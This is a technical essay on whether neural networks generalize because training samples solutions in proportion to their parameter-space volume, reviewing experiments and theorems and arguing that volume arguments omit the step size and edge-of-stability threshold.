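The prior volume of a function is the probability that weights drawn at random from the initialization distribution compute that function, wherever those weights lie. The flat-minimum volume of a single solution is the size of the low-loss region around it. The idea of flat-minimum volume goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who in 1997 described a flat minimum as a large region of weights with similarly small error, as Scherlis and Belrose (2025) recount in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*.

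The two-weight model f(x) = w₁w₂x shows how prior volume differs from flat-minimum volume. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, so they count toward the same prior volume. Their flat-minimum volumes differ because the strip of weights whose product is within 0.01 of 1 is about 0.014 wide at (1, 1) but only 0.002 wide at (10, 0.1).

The argument from flat minima relies on parameter space having many dimensions. If one region is 10% wider than another in each of 1,000 directions, its volume is about 2 × 10^41 times as large (1.1^1000). *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* calls this a "blessing" of dimensionality and argues that it makes optimizers settle into minima that generalize well.

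The argument from prior volume relies on random parameters being relatively likely to produce simple functions. For example, a classifier might have seven inputs, each 0 or 1, multiply each input by a weight, and answer "yes" if the sum is above zero and "no" otherwise. If coin flips decided its answers to all 128 possible combinations of inputs, the probability of getting "no" every time would be 1 in 2^128, or about 1 in 3 × 10^38. But if the seven weights are random, with positive and negative values equally likely, there is a 1 in 128 chance that they are all negative, which makes the classifier always answer "no".

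Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, cite a general bound from information theory. Up to a constant factor, a function's prior volume is at most 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of its shortest description. The bound limits the volume of complex functions, but it doesn't guarantee a bias toward simple ones, since a network whose volume was spread evenly over all functions would also satisfy it.

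This explanation of generalization works only if most of the volume that fits the training data belongs to functions that generalize, and training finds functions roughly in proportion to their volume. Here, "volume hypothesis" means the second claim, though some researchers use the name for the first.

### Does training behave like random sampling?

Mingard and colleagues compared two probabilities for each function that fits the training data. The first is the probability that SGD, started from random weights, ends at that function. The second is the probability of getting the function by drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit. If three functions fit, with prior volumes of 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001, they would make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the draws that are kept. The second probability is a Bayesian posterior, with prior volume as the prior and the training data ruling out every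 function that doesn't fit.

In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images. They treated two networks as computing the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, which allows about 10^30 functions. They estimated the probabilities for SGD by training a million networks, stopping each one once it classified every training image correctly. Randomly chosen weights would almost never fit all 10,000 images, so they estimated the posterior by drawing a million samples from a Gaussian process, which describes the functions that infinitely wide networks with random weights compute.

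For the most probable functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples covered 97.70% of the probability for SGD and 99.96% for the Gaussian process. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

The agreement is close, but the result is narrower than it looks from the figure of 10^30. Both methods label about 98 of the 100 test images correctly, so the most probable functions differ only on a few hard images. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were nearly independent. The match may therefore show little more than that both methods tend to mislabel the same images, at similar rates.

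They saw strong correlations with other architectures, with datasets of clothing pictures and movie reviews, and with four variants of SGD. They also varied the batch size and step size. With Adam and cross-entropy, the average test errors on the digits were:

| Batch size | Step size | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | default | 1.13% |
| 128 | default | 2.20% |
| 512 | default | 2.67% |
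| 512 | four times the default | 2.14% |

The probabilities stayed strongly correlated with the posterior across step sizes from 0.01 to 8 times the default. Mingard and colleagues conclude that prior volume determines the outcome "to first order" and that optimizer settings have second-order effects. In their view, prior volume explains why overparameterized networks generalize at all, while the settings matter for improving a network that already generalizes. This distinction is reasonable, but the effects are "second-order" on a logarithmic scale that spans many powers of ten. Changing the batch size alone more than doubled the number of test errors.

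The agreement weakens in two of Mingard and colleagues' results. In one, they ran the same comparison with the neural tangent kernel, a model of training in an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. The functions it found covered only 65.8% of SGD's probability, and they suggest that the tiny step size may be the reason. In the other, they replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. The functions that both methods found then covered 99.3% of the posterior but only 24.3% of the probability for training, and the average test error was 13.4% for training and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. They explain that differences in volume determine the outcome only when they are large enough to outweigh everything else that affects training, and these differences are smaller with noisy labels.

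Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, became interested in this explanation because they want to predict how trained networks will behave in new situations. If prior volume determines most of what a network learns, they can study the architecture's bias without following every step of training. They could also ask whether a bias toward simplicity favors networks that pursue goals of their own. Skeptics pointed out that the tasks were small and that Gaussian processes don't learn new internal features as practical networks do, so the agreement might not hold on harder problems. Defenders accepted that feature learning, narrow networks and very large models were open questions, but they considered the architecture a sensible default explanation until those cases were tested.

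### A strong version and a weaker one

Scherlis and Belrose state a strong form of the volume hypothesis, in which training samples from the Bayesian posterior over weights. The probability density of ending at weights w would then be proportional to ρ(w)e^(−L(w)), where ρ is the initialization density and L is the training loss, treated as a negative log-likelihood. Two settings of the weights with the same loss and the same initialization density would therefore have the same probability density after training.

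They think this is probably false for real networks, and the valley with curvatures 20 and 1 shows why. Suppose the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. After half a unit of gradient-flow time, the standard deviation is e^(−10), or 0.000045, in the steep direction and e^(−0.5), or 0.61, in the shallow one. In the posterior, the standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.71. Gradient flow therefore leaves the weights about 13,000 times as spread out in the shallow direction as in the steep one, compared with about 3 times in the posterior. Random noise of equal strength in every direction would eventually correct this, but minibatch noise is stronger in steep directions.

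Scherlis and Belrose find a weaker, "basin" version more realistic. In this version, the chance that training reaches a low-loss region is proportional to the initialization probability of the neighborhood that contains it. If one neighborhood has three times the probability of another, training should end there three times as often. This version doesn't specify where in the region training ends up. Neither version includes the step size.

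Like Fan and colleagues, they measure a neighborhood by moving in random directions from the trained weights, but they stop when the network's predictions have changed by a set amount. The "local volume" is the probability that random initial weights would fall inside this neighborhood. For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, they set the limit at an average KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ) of 0.01 nats. They estimate the probability at about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸). The denominator is a 1 followed by 360 million zeros, or nearly twelve zeros per weight.

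So guessing weights at random won't find a language model. But this doesn't count against the volume hypothesis, which concerns the *relative* volumes of solutions that fit the data. The estimate also understates the prior volume of the function Pythia computes, because it leaves out equivalent weights elsewhere in parameter space, such as those with two hidden units swapped.

The true local volume is also probably larger than the estimate. In 31 million dimensions, making a region 1% wider in every direction multiplies its ordinary volume by about 10^134,000, so a few directions in which the region extends unusually far can account for most of its volume, and random sampling usually misses them. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling flatter directions more often, but they don't know how close it is to the true volume.

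Their more informative test compares two image networks with 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other, training it to do badly on a separate set of images while still fitting its training set. The poisoned network generalized worse and ended with a smaller local volume, as the volume hypothesis would suggest. For much of training, however, its volume was larger than the normal network's. Fan and colleagues found the opposite relationship between volume and generalization when they varied the amount of data. The hypothesis is about how often training reaches each kind of solution, which neither experiment measured.

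### Guessing weights at random

The simplest way to sample by volume is to draw random weights until some happen to fit the training data. Chiang, Ni and colleagues did this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* and reported that, with very few training examples, both this method and another gradient-free search gave test accuracy comparable to SGD's. They concluded that generalization doesn't depend strongly on the choice of optimizer.

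*Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes this result to the architecture. Random sampling still works with squared error in place of cross-entropy, but it fails with an architecture designed to have no bias toward simple functions. Ordinary networks also have bad solutions with low loss, but random sampling rarely finds them.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the comparison to SGD depends on the initial weights. They trained 2,000 small convolutional networks on 16 images of handwritten 0s and 7s and found another 2,000 by guessing. With initial weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiments, SGD averaged 83.6% on test images and guessing 82.8%. With a standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3%, while guessing hardly changed. The scale of the weights makes no difference to guessing because multiplying a layer of their ReLU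 networks by a positive number doesn't change any classification. It matters for SGD because large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as every label is right, and training practically stops.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks they had found by guessing, which already fit all the training images. SGD improved the test accuracy of almost all of them. At least with so little data, the solutions that SGD tends to reach must take up only a small share of the volume of parameter space where networks fit the training images.

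Widening the networks helped SGD but made little difference to guessing. Adding layers made guessing worse and either hurt SGD or did not affect it, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

These experiments used at most 32 training images from two classes because larger sets, or sets with more classes, are much harder to fit by chance. Random answers would fit 32 such images about once in 4 billion tries, and 30 images from ten classes about once in 10^30.

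### Counting solutions with more data

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) avoided this limit by estimating how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. Their networks have about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, so volume is the number of settings.

They used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. It takes a random walk through weight space, flipping a few weights at a time, and keeps a running estimate of how common each combination of accuracies is. The walk always accepts a move to a rarer combination but only sometimes accepts a move to a more common one. Each visit raises the estimate for the current combination, which makes the walk less likely to return. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates give their relative counts, even if these differ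 by many powers of ten. The longest run took 645 hours.

The table gives test accuracies for the basic network. The "random" column shows the accuracy at which the number of perfectly fitting weight settings peaks, and a randomly sampled one would almost always have about that accuracy. For comparison, Pakman and colleagues trained the same binary networks with Adam, using either full-batch or minibatch gradients.

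| Dataset | Training examples | Random | Full-batch | Minibatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

With a few exceptions, the advantage of gradient training shrank as the training set grew, both in these runs and in wider and deeper networks. Pakman and colleagues use this to reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, who used much more data. In many of that study's models, most low-loss solutions generalized at least as well as those from well-tuned SGD. On this view, the optimizer's bias matters most when data is scarce, and the architecture's bias matters more as the amount of data grows.

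The trend is real, but 600 examples is a small training set, and random sampling did worse than gradient training in every case. Whether it is catching up also depends on the measure. On digits with full-batch gradients, the gap fell from 30 points to 13.5, but random sampling's error rate rose from 1.7 to 2.2 times that of gradient training. Binary weights also differ from the continuous weights of ordinary networks, as Pakman and colleagues acknowledge.

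They also argue that volume isn't a fundamental explanation, because whether a solution generalizes depends on the test data as well as on the network. They consider the architecture's bias toward simple functions more basic, and say that good solutions have large volumes when the right answer happens to be simple.

### What theorems say about random sampling

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorization, in which a product of weight matrices must reconstruct an unknown matrix from a few measurements. It proves that with activations such as tanh, generalization from random guessing becomes no better than chance as width grows, although gradient descent with small steps provably generalizes in a two-layer linear case. It also proves that in a linear version with normalized weights, generalization from random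 guessing becomes perfect as depth grows, if the unknown matrix has rank one, the simplest possible structure.

The most general positive result comes from Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*. They study ReLU networks whose continuous weights are drawn uniformly from all settings within a fixed range that fit the training data. If a small network can compute the true function, many weight settings of a larger network compute it too, because the weights that the small network doesn't need are partly free to vary.

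This is easiest to see with discrete weights, which earlier proofs assumed. If each weight has three possible values, a simple function that fixes 20 weights has 3^30, or about 200 trillion, times as much volume as a more complex one that fixes 50. With continuous weights, an exact copy of the small network has zero volume, so Madhow and Wang show that the small network's weights can all vary slightly without changing its outputs much.

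Suppose the large network has width W and depth D, the small one has width w and depth d, and there are n training examples. With high probability, the sampled network is wrong on at most a fraction of new inputs of order

wdWD/n

ignoring logarithms and the number of inputs and outputs. "Wrong" means off by more than a small tolerance. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has more than nine million weights. The bound can therefore be useful with far fewer examples than weights. It gets worse as W grows, so it doesn't conflict with the result that guessing fails in very wide matrix factorizations.

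Madhow and Wang chose what they call the "dumbest possible" learning rule to isolate the part of generalization that doesn't depend on the optimizer. Their theorem shows that an architecture can create a strong bias by itself, but not that gradient descent samples solutions the way their rule does.

They also allow for wrong labels. If m of the n labels are wrong, the bound becomes W(wD + m)d/n. For the same network with 1% of the labels wrong, the bound is at least 30 no matter how much data there is, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

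## Why is the step size missing from volume arguments, and can it be put in?

The Bayesian posterior in the strong volume hypothesis is proportional to ρ(w)e^(−L(w)). Neither the initialization density ρ nor the training loss L depends on the step size η, so the posterior is the same at every step size.

On the toy loss ½(xy − 1)², gradient descent can settle at the minimum (5, 0.2) when the step size η is 0.05 but not when it is 0.1. The posterior odds between (5, 0.2) and (1, 1) are the same for both step sizes, so they can't predict this change.

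The same argument applies to functions. Mingard and colleagues compared how often training reaches a function with a posterior that depends only on prior volumes and the training data. The step size is part of the optimizer's update rule, so it can affect how often training reaches a function but not the posterior.

Suppose training reaches some function in 60% of runs at one step size and in 40% at another. The posterior gives that function the same probability at both step sizes, so it must be off by at least 10 percentage points at one of them, even with exact volumes. This hypothetical example doesn't show how large such differences are in practice. If the frequency of each function barely changed with step size, a posterior could still predict those frequencies very well.

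No published paper seems to compare volume arguments directly with the 2/η threshold. The closest work is on variational learning, which trains a whole distribution of weights. The comparison therefore joins two separate literatures, and the independence argument and the toy-loss calculations are inferences from published definitions, not published results. (The vocabulary can mislead here. Statisticians also use a "learning rate η" in generalized Bayesian inference, as in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), but theirs sets how strongly the data count against the prior. It isn't a step size.)

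### Why probabilities leave it out

Changing the units of the weights changes the step sizes at which gradient descent converges, but it doesn't change posterior probabilities. For example, the loss ½(w − 1)² has curvature 1, so gradient descent converges for step sizes η below 2. If we write w = 10v and train v instead, the loss becomes ½(10v − 1)², the curvature is 100, and η must be below 0.02. The posterior over functions stays the same if the prior on v is made ten times narrower to match.

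Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, treat this as an advantage. They work with the Bayesian evidence, which is the probability a model assigns to the training labels, averaged over its prior. They answer Dinh and colleagues' rescaling objection by arguing that the prior must be rescaled along with the weights to keep the model the same, and that rescaling both leaves the evidence unchanged.

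That makes the evidence a more promising explanation of generalization than raw sharpness. But it also removes the information needed to tell whether gradient descent is stable at a given step size.

### A preference where gradient descent has a limit

Flat-minimum volume looks more closely related to the stability threshold because it depends on curvature. On the toy loss, a band of low loss surrounds the curve xy = 1. At a small distance s from the curve, the loss is about ½Ss², so the band's width is proportional to 1/√S. The sharpness S is 2 at (1, 1) and 25.04 at (5, 0.2), so the band is √(25.04/2) ≈ 3.5 times wider at (1, 1).

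Sampling low-loss weights uniformly would therefore give 3.5 times as many points near (1, 1) as near (5, 0.2), for equal lengths of the curve. This bias toward (1, 1) is mild and is the same at every step size. Gradient descent has no such bias at η = 0.05, where both minima are stable, and it can't settle at (5, 0.2) at η = 0.1.

The ratio of 3.5 also depends on how one defines the volume. Fan and colleagues, who measure it along straight lines from the solution, point out that their volume can be identical for two rescaled copies of a network. This happens with the toy loss, where multiplying x by 5 and dividing y by 5 turns the region around (1, 1) into the region around (5, 0.2) without changing its area, so the ratio is 1.

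A prior can push the ratio the other way. If x and y come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the prior density is about 100,000 times lower at (5, 0.2) than at (1, 1). A volume argument can thus favor the flatter minimum strongly, slightly or not at all, depending on how volume is defined, but the answer does not change with η under any of these definitions.

### One eigenvalue among many

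In many dimensions the two quantities come apart further. For a minimum whose Hessian has eigenvalues h₁, h₂ and so on, Smith and Le give the approximation

log evidence ≈ −C − ½ Σ ln(hᵢ/r)

where C is the loss at the minimum, including a penalty on large weights, and r is the strength of that penalty. The sum makes volume depend on the product of all the eigenvalues, while stability depends only on the largest. (Overparameterized networks have many eigenvalues near zero, for which the formula breaks down. Smith and Le propose leaving out any that are smaller than r.)

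Cutting the largest eigenvalue tenfold, with the others unchanged, adds ½ ln 10, or about 1.15 nats (natural-log units), to the log evidence and makes the volume 3.2 times larger. Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for Pythia 31M corresponds to about 830 million nats. A tenfold change in sharpness could easily decide whether gradient descent is stable, but it would be too small to notice in a volume estimate of that size.

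The two criteria can even disagree about which minimum is better. Let η = 0.01, so the threshold is 200, and compare two minima with the same loss:

| | Minimum A | Minimum B |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 250, 1, 1 | 150, 150, 150 |
| Product | 250 | 3,375,000 |
| Relative volume | 116 | 1 |
| Stable at η = 0.01? | No | Yes |

A volume argument favors A by 116 to 1, but gradient descent can settle only at B.

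In a real network, the step size may well change other eigenvalues too. Several often reach the threshold together, and each one that ends up ten times lower adds another 1.15 nats to the log evidence. The remaining directions could matter more because there are so many of them. If the curvature fell by just 1% in each of 1,000 directions, the log evidence would rise by 5 nats. A larger step size could therefore lead to a solution with much more volume or with less, and the change in sharpness alone doesn't determine which.

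### The local learning coefficient

*Singular learning theory* is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many weight settings compute the same function. It replaces the count of weights with a measure of how fast the low-loss volume shrinks as one demands a lower loss. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define this for a single minimum. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then in the usual case

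V(ε) ≈ cε^λ

for small ε, and λ is the local learning coefficient. For the loss w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, so halving ε halves the volume. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ is ¼, and halving ε reduces the volume by only 16%. A lower coefficient means a less complex solution, one that takes fewer bits to specify.

Curvature affects c but not λ. Scherlis and Belrose note that λ is half the number of weights whenever the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues, however large or small the eigenvalues are. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives a similar rule for the simplest cases with zero eigenvalues, where the minima form a smooth surface. There, λ is half the number of independent directions that lead off the surface. On the toy loss, one direction leads off the curve xy = 1, so λ is ½ at every minimum, including (1, 1) and (5, 0.2), whatever the value of η. This is because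 a smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged, a property that Lau and colleagues wanted and proved.

The coefficient matters for the posterior because, with n training examples, the log of the posterior mass near a minimum is roughly −nL − λ ln n, up to a constant that is the same for all minima. The superposition paper studies a small network whose solutions correspond to polygons. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and a coefficient of 7, while the hexagon has a lower loss of 0.04819 but a higher coefficient of 8.5. Taking only these two terms, the hexagon becomes more probable than the pentagon at about 450 examples. More data can therefore reverse the posterior odds between solutions, but changing the step size can't, because it doesn't appear in the formula.

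Yet the step size does affect the coefficient of the solution that training reaches. When Lau and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 using SGD, larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum each led to lower estimated coefficients and higher test accuracy. They caution that nobody knows the true coefficients for such a network, so only comparisons between similar runs are meaningful.

This drop probably reflects more than lower sharpness. The estimate comes from letting the weights wander randomly near the solution, with a pull of strength γ back toward it, and averaging the rise in loss. In a quadratic valley, a direction with curvature h then contributes

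½ · kh/(kh + γ)

where k = n/ln n. Each direction contributes between 0 and ½, so cutting the largest eigenvalue alone can't lower the estimate by more than ½. Any larger drop has to involve other directions.

These experiments show that the coefficient can describe an effect of the step size after the fact, but they don't give a way to calculate that effect beforehand. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it "a central open question" whether the geometry in singular learning theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

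### Restricting the prior to stable weights

The most direct way to put the step size into the formula is to give zero probability to all weights with S above 2/η and leave the rest of the posterior unchanged. This excludes unstable solutions.

On the toy loss it is possible to calculate how much this removes. Draw x and y from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and keep the pairs whose product is very close to 1:

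| Step size | Threshold | Share of kept pairs that are too sharp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 61% |

None of this changes what the model predicts, since every pair computes f(x) = x. In general, the restriction multiplies each function's prior volume by the share of that volume with sharpness at most 2/η. If this share is 1% for every function that fits the data, the odds between functions stay the same even though 99% of their weight settings are excluded. The odds change only if the share differs between functions, as it does in the earlier model whose coefficients are squared weights. Each function in that model has a single weight setting apart from signs, so its share is either 1 or 0, and a larger step size can remove the function with the smallest coefficients.

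The restricted prior might therefore be a useful approximation, but it has several weaknesses as an explanation. Its limit of 2/η comes from the analysis of gradient descent, not from Bayes' rule. Each training method needs its own limit, and Adam's also depends on recent gradients, so no restriction on the weights alone can express it. And because S is the sharpness of the training loss, this "prior" depends on the training data.

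The restricted posterior also does not depend on the path of training. On the toy loss, two runs with the same start and the same final step size can end at different minima if their earlier step sizes differ. Both minima satisfy the restriction for the final step size, so the restricted posterior cannot be used to predict which one each run reaches.

Finally, the restriction allows every sharpness up to 2/η but doesn't explain why networks so often end up close to the limit. Litman's criticism of earlier theories of the edge of stability applies here too. The restricted posterior could explain this if most of the weights that fit the data are sharper than 2/η, since cutting them off might leave most of the remaining probability just below the limit. This doesn't happen in the toy model at small step sizes, where the median sharpness of the kept pairs is only 2.4. Whether it happens in real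 networks is an open question, which someone could investigate by sampling from the posterior of a small network and measuring the sharpness.

### Treating minibatch noise as temperature

An older repair puts the step size in through the randomness of SGD. Minibatch noise keeps the weights moving, much as heat keeps molecules moving, and larger steps amplify it. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, work out the resulting spread around a minimum. In one dimension, with curvature a and minibatch gradients of variance v, the variance of the weight is

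ηv/(2a)

The spread grows with the step size and, because v is inversely proportional to the batch size, shrinks as the batch size grows. Mandt and colleagues use this relationship to approximate a fixed posterior, choosing the step size that makes SGD match it as closely as possible.

The formula contains η but not the stability threshold, because it assumes steps so small that one can replace SGD with a smooth random process. Without that assumption, the variance is

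ηv/(a(2 − ηa))

For small ηa the two formulas agree. At ηa = 1 the true variance is twice the approximation, at 1.9 it is 20 times as large, and at 2 it is infinite, although the smooth process is still stable there. Mandt and colleagues also assume that the weights stay in one quadratic valley, so their result covers the spread around a minimum but not the choice between minima.

Smith and Le apply the idea to that choice. They derive a noise scale

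g = η(N/B − 1)

for N training examples and batches of size B. If the noise were equally strong in all directions and everywhere in weight space, SGD would eventually sample weights in proportion to e^(−C/T), where the temperature T is proportional to g. They propose that the noise drives training away from sharp minima, and that an intermediate amount of it is best. In a network with 800 hidden units trained on 1,000 images of digits, the batch size with the highest test accuracy was proportional to the step size over two orders of magnitude, as they had predicted.

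This is good evidence that the ratio of step size to batch size matters. But when they raised η above about 3, the best achievable accuracy fell rapidly. They attribute this to "discretization error": the steps were too long for the smooth process to describe. Their theory thus treats the effects of long steps, including the edge of stability, as a failure of the approximation.

Even ideal noise wouldn't produce a limit on sharpness. At temperature T, the probability mass in a slice across the toy loss's valley is proportional to √(T/S), where S is the sharpness. Raising the temperature increases this mass by the same factor at (1, 1) and (5, 0.2), so the odds remain 3.5 to 1 in favor of (1, 1). Temperature changes the odds only between minima that differ in loss or in their learning coefficients.

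The most serious problem is that g is zero when B = N. In Smith and Le's experiment, with η = 1, g is about 32 for batches of 30 images and zero for the full batch of 1,000. Sharpness still levels off at 2/η in full-batch training, so noise can't create the threshold. Minibatch noise shifts the level at which sharpness settles, but Liao and colleagues' derivation of that shift starts from a threshold that exists without noise.

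*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) combines noise with the learning coefficient. It models late training as diffusion through a porous material, where the local geometry determines how easily the weights can spread. If the process settles into a steady state, the probability of weights w is proportional to e^(−γL/D), where γ plays the role of the step size and D measures how freely the weights move near w. Raising this distribution to a suitable power and multiplying by a prior recovers the Bayesian posterior. On this account, SGD samples from an altered posterior that also reflects which solutions are accessible.

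They trained many small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD reached one cluster more often than the posterior implied, but after the correction the two distributions nearly matched, with a KL divergence of 0.009. They chose the correction's length scale by comparing the theory with the SGD results, so the close match is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks.

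Ordinary volume arguments lack accessibility, and adding it is sensible. But the theory assumes large batches and small step sizes, and it has no stability threshold. It also isn't clear that the steady state exists. The conference abstract by Hennick and De Baerdemacker adds the words "if it exists", and one of their own measurements gives reason to doubt it. In a ResNet, the distance the weights had moved grew as the number of steps to the power 0.004. At that rate, a million times as many steps would take the weights only about 6% farther, so they could hardly explore distant solutions.

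### Variational learning

Variational learning comes closest to a direct test, because it uses a Bayesian objective but minimizes it by gradient descent. The version that Ghosh and colleagues analyze looks for a distribution of weights q that minimizes

average loss under q − entropy of q

where entropy measures how spread out q is. The best q is the one closest to the posterior, and the objective doesn't contain the step size. Yet in their experiments with a fixed amount of noise, sharpness settles near 2/η times a factor below one.

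The factor comes from a short calculation. Let the loss be ½am², where m is the center of q, and let each step average the gradient over M noisy copies of the weight, with noise variance σ². After one step, the average of m² is

(1 − ηa)²m² + η²a²σ²/M

This is smaller than before only if

a < (2/η) · 1/(1 + σ²/(Mm²))

When η = 0.01 and the noise is as large as m, the limit falls from 200 to 100 with one copy and to 160 with four. Ghosh and colleagues write their formula in terms of the gradient instead of m, which makes it look more complicated, but it is equivalent in one dimension.

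Marusic, Wenger and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors*, drop the entropy term and train the size of the noise along with the weights. They prove a limit of the same kind for linear regression. When the noise in the gradient is about as strong as the signal, the factor is about 1/(1 + 1/M), where M is the number of copies. The sharpness of a small neural network roughly followed this factor as they varied M. Using fewer copies gave flatter minima and better results on unusual test data.

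In both papers, the factor approaches one as M grows and the gradient estimate becomes exact. So the reduction comes from sampling a finite number of copies, and the 2/η comes from taking finite steps. Neither comes from the Bayesian objective. Ghosh and colleagues also trained with a variational version of Adam and found that larger steps and smaller batches reached lower values of the same objective. They conclude that minimizing it "is not, by itself, sufficient to guarantee flat minima".

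The lower limit marks where the loss stops falling on average, not where training diverges. On a quadratic, the weights stay bounded for any curvature below 2/η, and once they only jitter around the minimum, the two sides of the condition balance automatically. Sharpness that matches the formula is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Stronger evidence is that sharpness itself fell when Ghosh and colleagues added noise or used fewer copies at the same step size.

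None of these repairs derives the effect of the step size from volume. They either take the threshold from the analysis of gradient descent or include η without the threshold.

### How much does the omission matter?

Defenders of the volume hypothesis can accept all this and reply that the step size has little effect on which function is learned. Mingard and colleagues found that the posterior probabilities of functions that fit the training data can vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude. If the step size changes a function's probability by a factor of ten, volume still accounts for nearly all of the variation. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent has other biases but argue that volume explains much of generalization without them. Pakman and colleagues found that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks with more data, which also fits this reply.

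No experiment has measured how the step size changes the probabilities of functions at the edge of stability. Mingard and colleagues varied the step size, but they normally stopped each run as soon as the network fit the training set. Many of those runs may have ended before the sharpness reached the threshold, so the step size would have had little chance to affect the results.

A modified version of their experiment could settle the question for small networks. It would train at least 10,000 networks at each of several step sizes, using full-batch gradient descent and squared error, with the same sets of starting weights at each step size. Two of the step sizes should be small enough that sharpness never reaches 2/η, and the others should be larger. Every run should continue to the same low training loss, well past perfect classification, so that differences in training progress aren't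 mistaken for differences in bias.

As in the original study, the labels a network gives to a fixed set of test images would define its function. The images need to be hard enough that trained networks often disagree on them, because easy images would make all the functions look alike. A function with a probability of 10% would appear about 1,000 times in 10,000 runs, give or take 30, so even modest changes in its probability would be visible. Comparing the networks' numerical outputs as well would reveal differences that don't change the labels.

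We would also need to check which runs were at the edge. A blog post from the Poggio Lab recommends raising the step size slightly at a checkpoint to see whether the loss spikes, which is the kind of test Andreyev and Beneventano used.

The main measurement is the difference between the distributions of functions at two step sizes. A convenient measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of functions. If this distance is 0.3, any posterior that ignores the step size must be at least 0.15 away from one of the two distributions. This bound doesn't require estimating the posterior, which is useful because the Gaussian-process estimate applies to very wide networks, which may sharpen less. The two small step sizes serve as a control because they should give nearly the same distribution.

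If the distributions also barely differ between small and large step sizes, the volume side's reply is correct for that task, and the step size mostly selects among weights that compute the same functions. The experiment should include some training sets with wrong labels, because the agreement Mingard and colleagues found was weakest there, and theory for networks with one input predicts that large steps prevent memorization of such labels. If the distributions differ substantially on those sets, sampling from the posterior with and without the restriction S ≤ 2/η would show whether the restriction alone accounts for the change or the path of training also matters.
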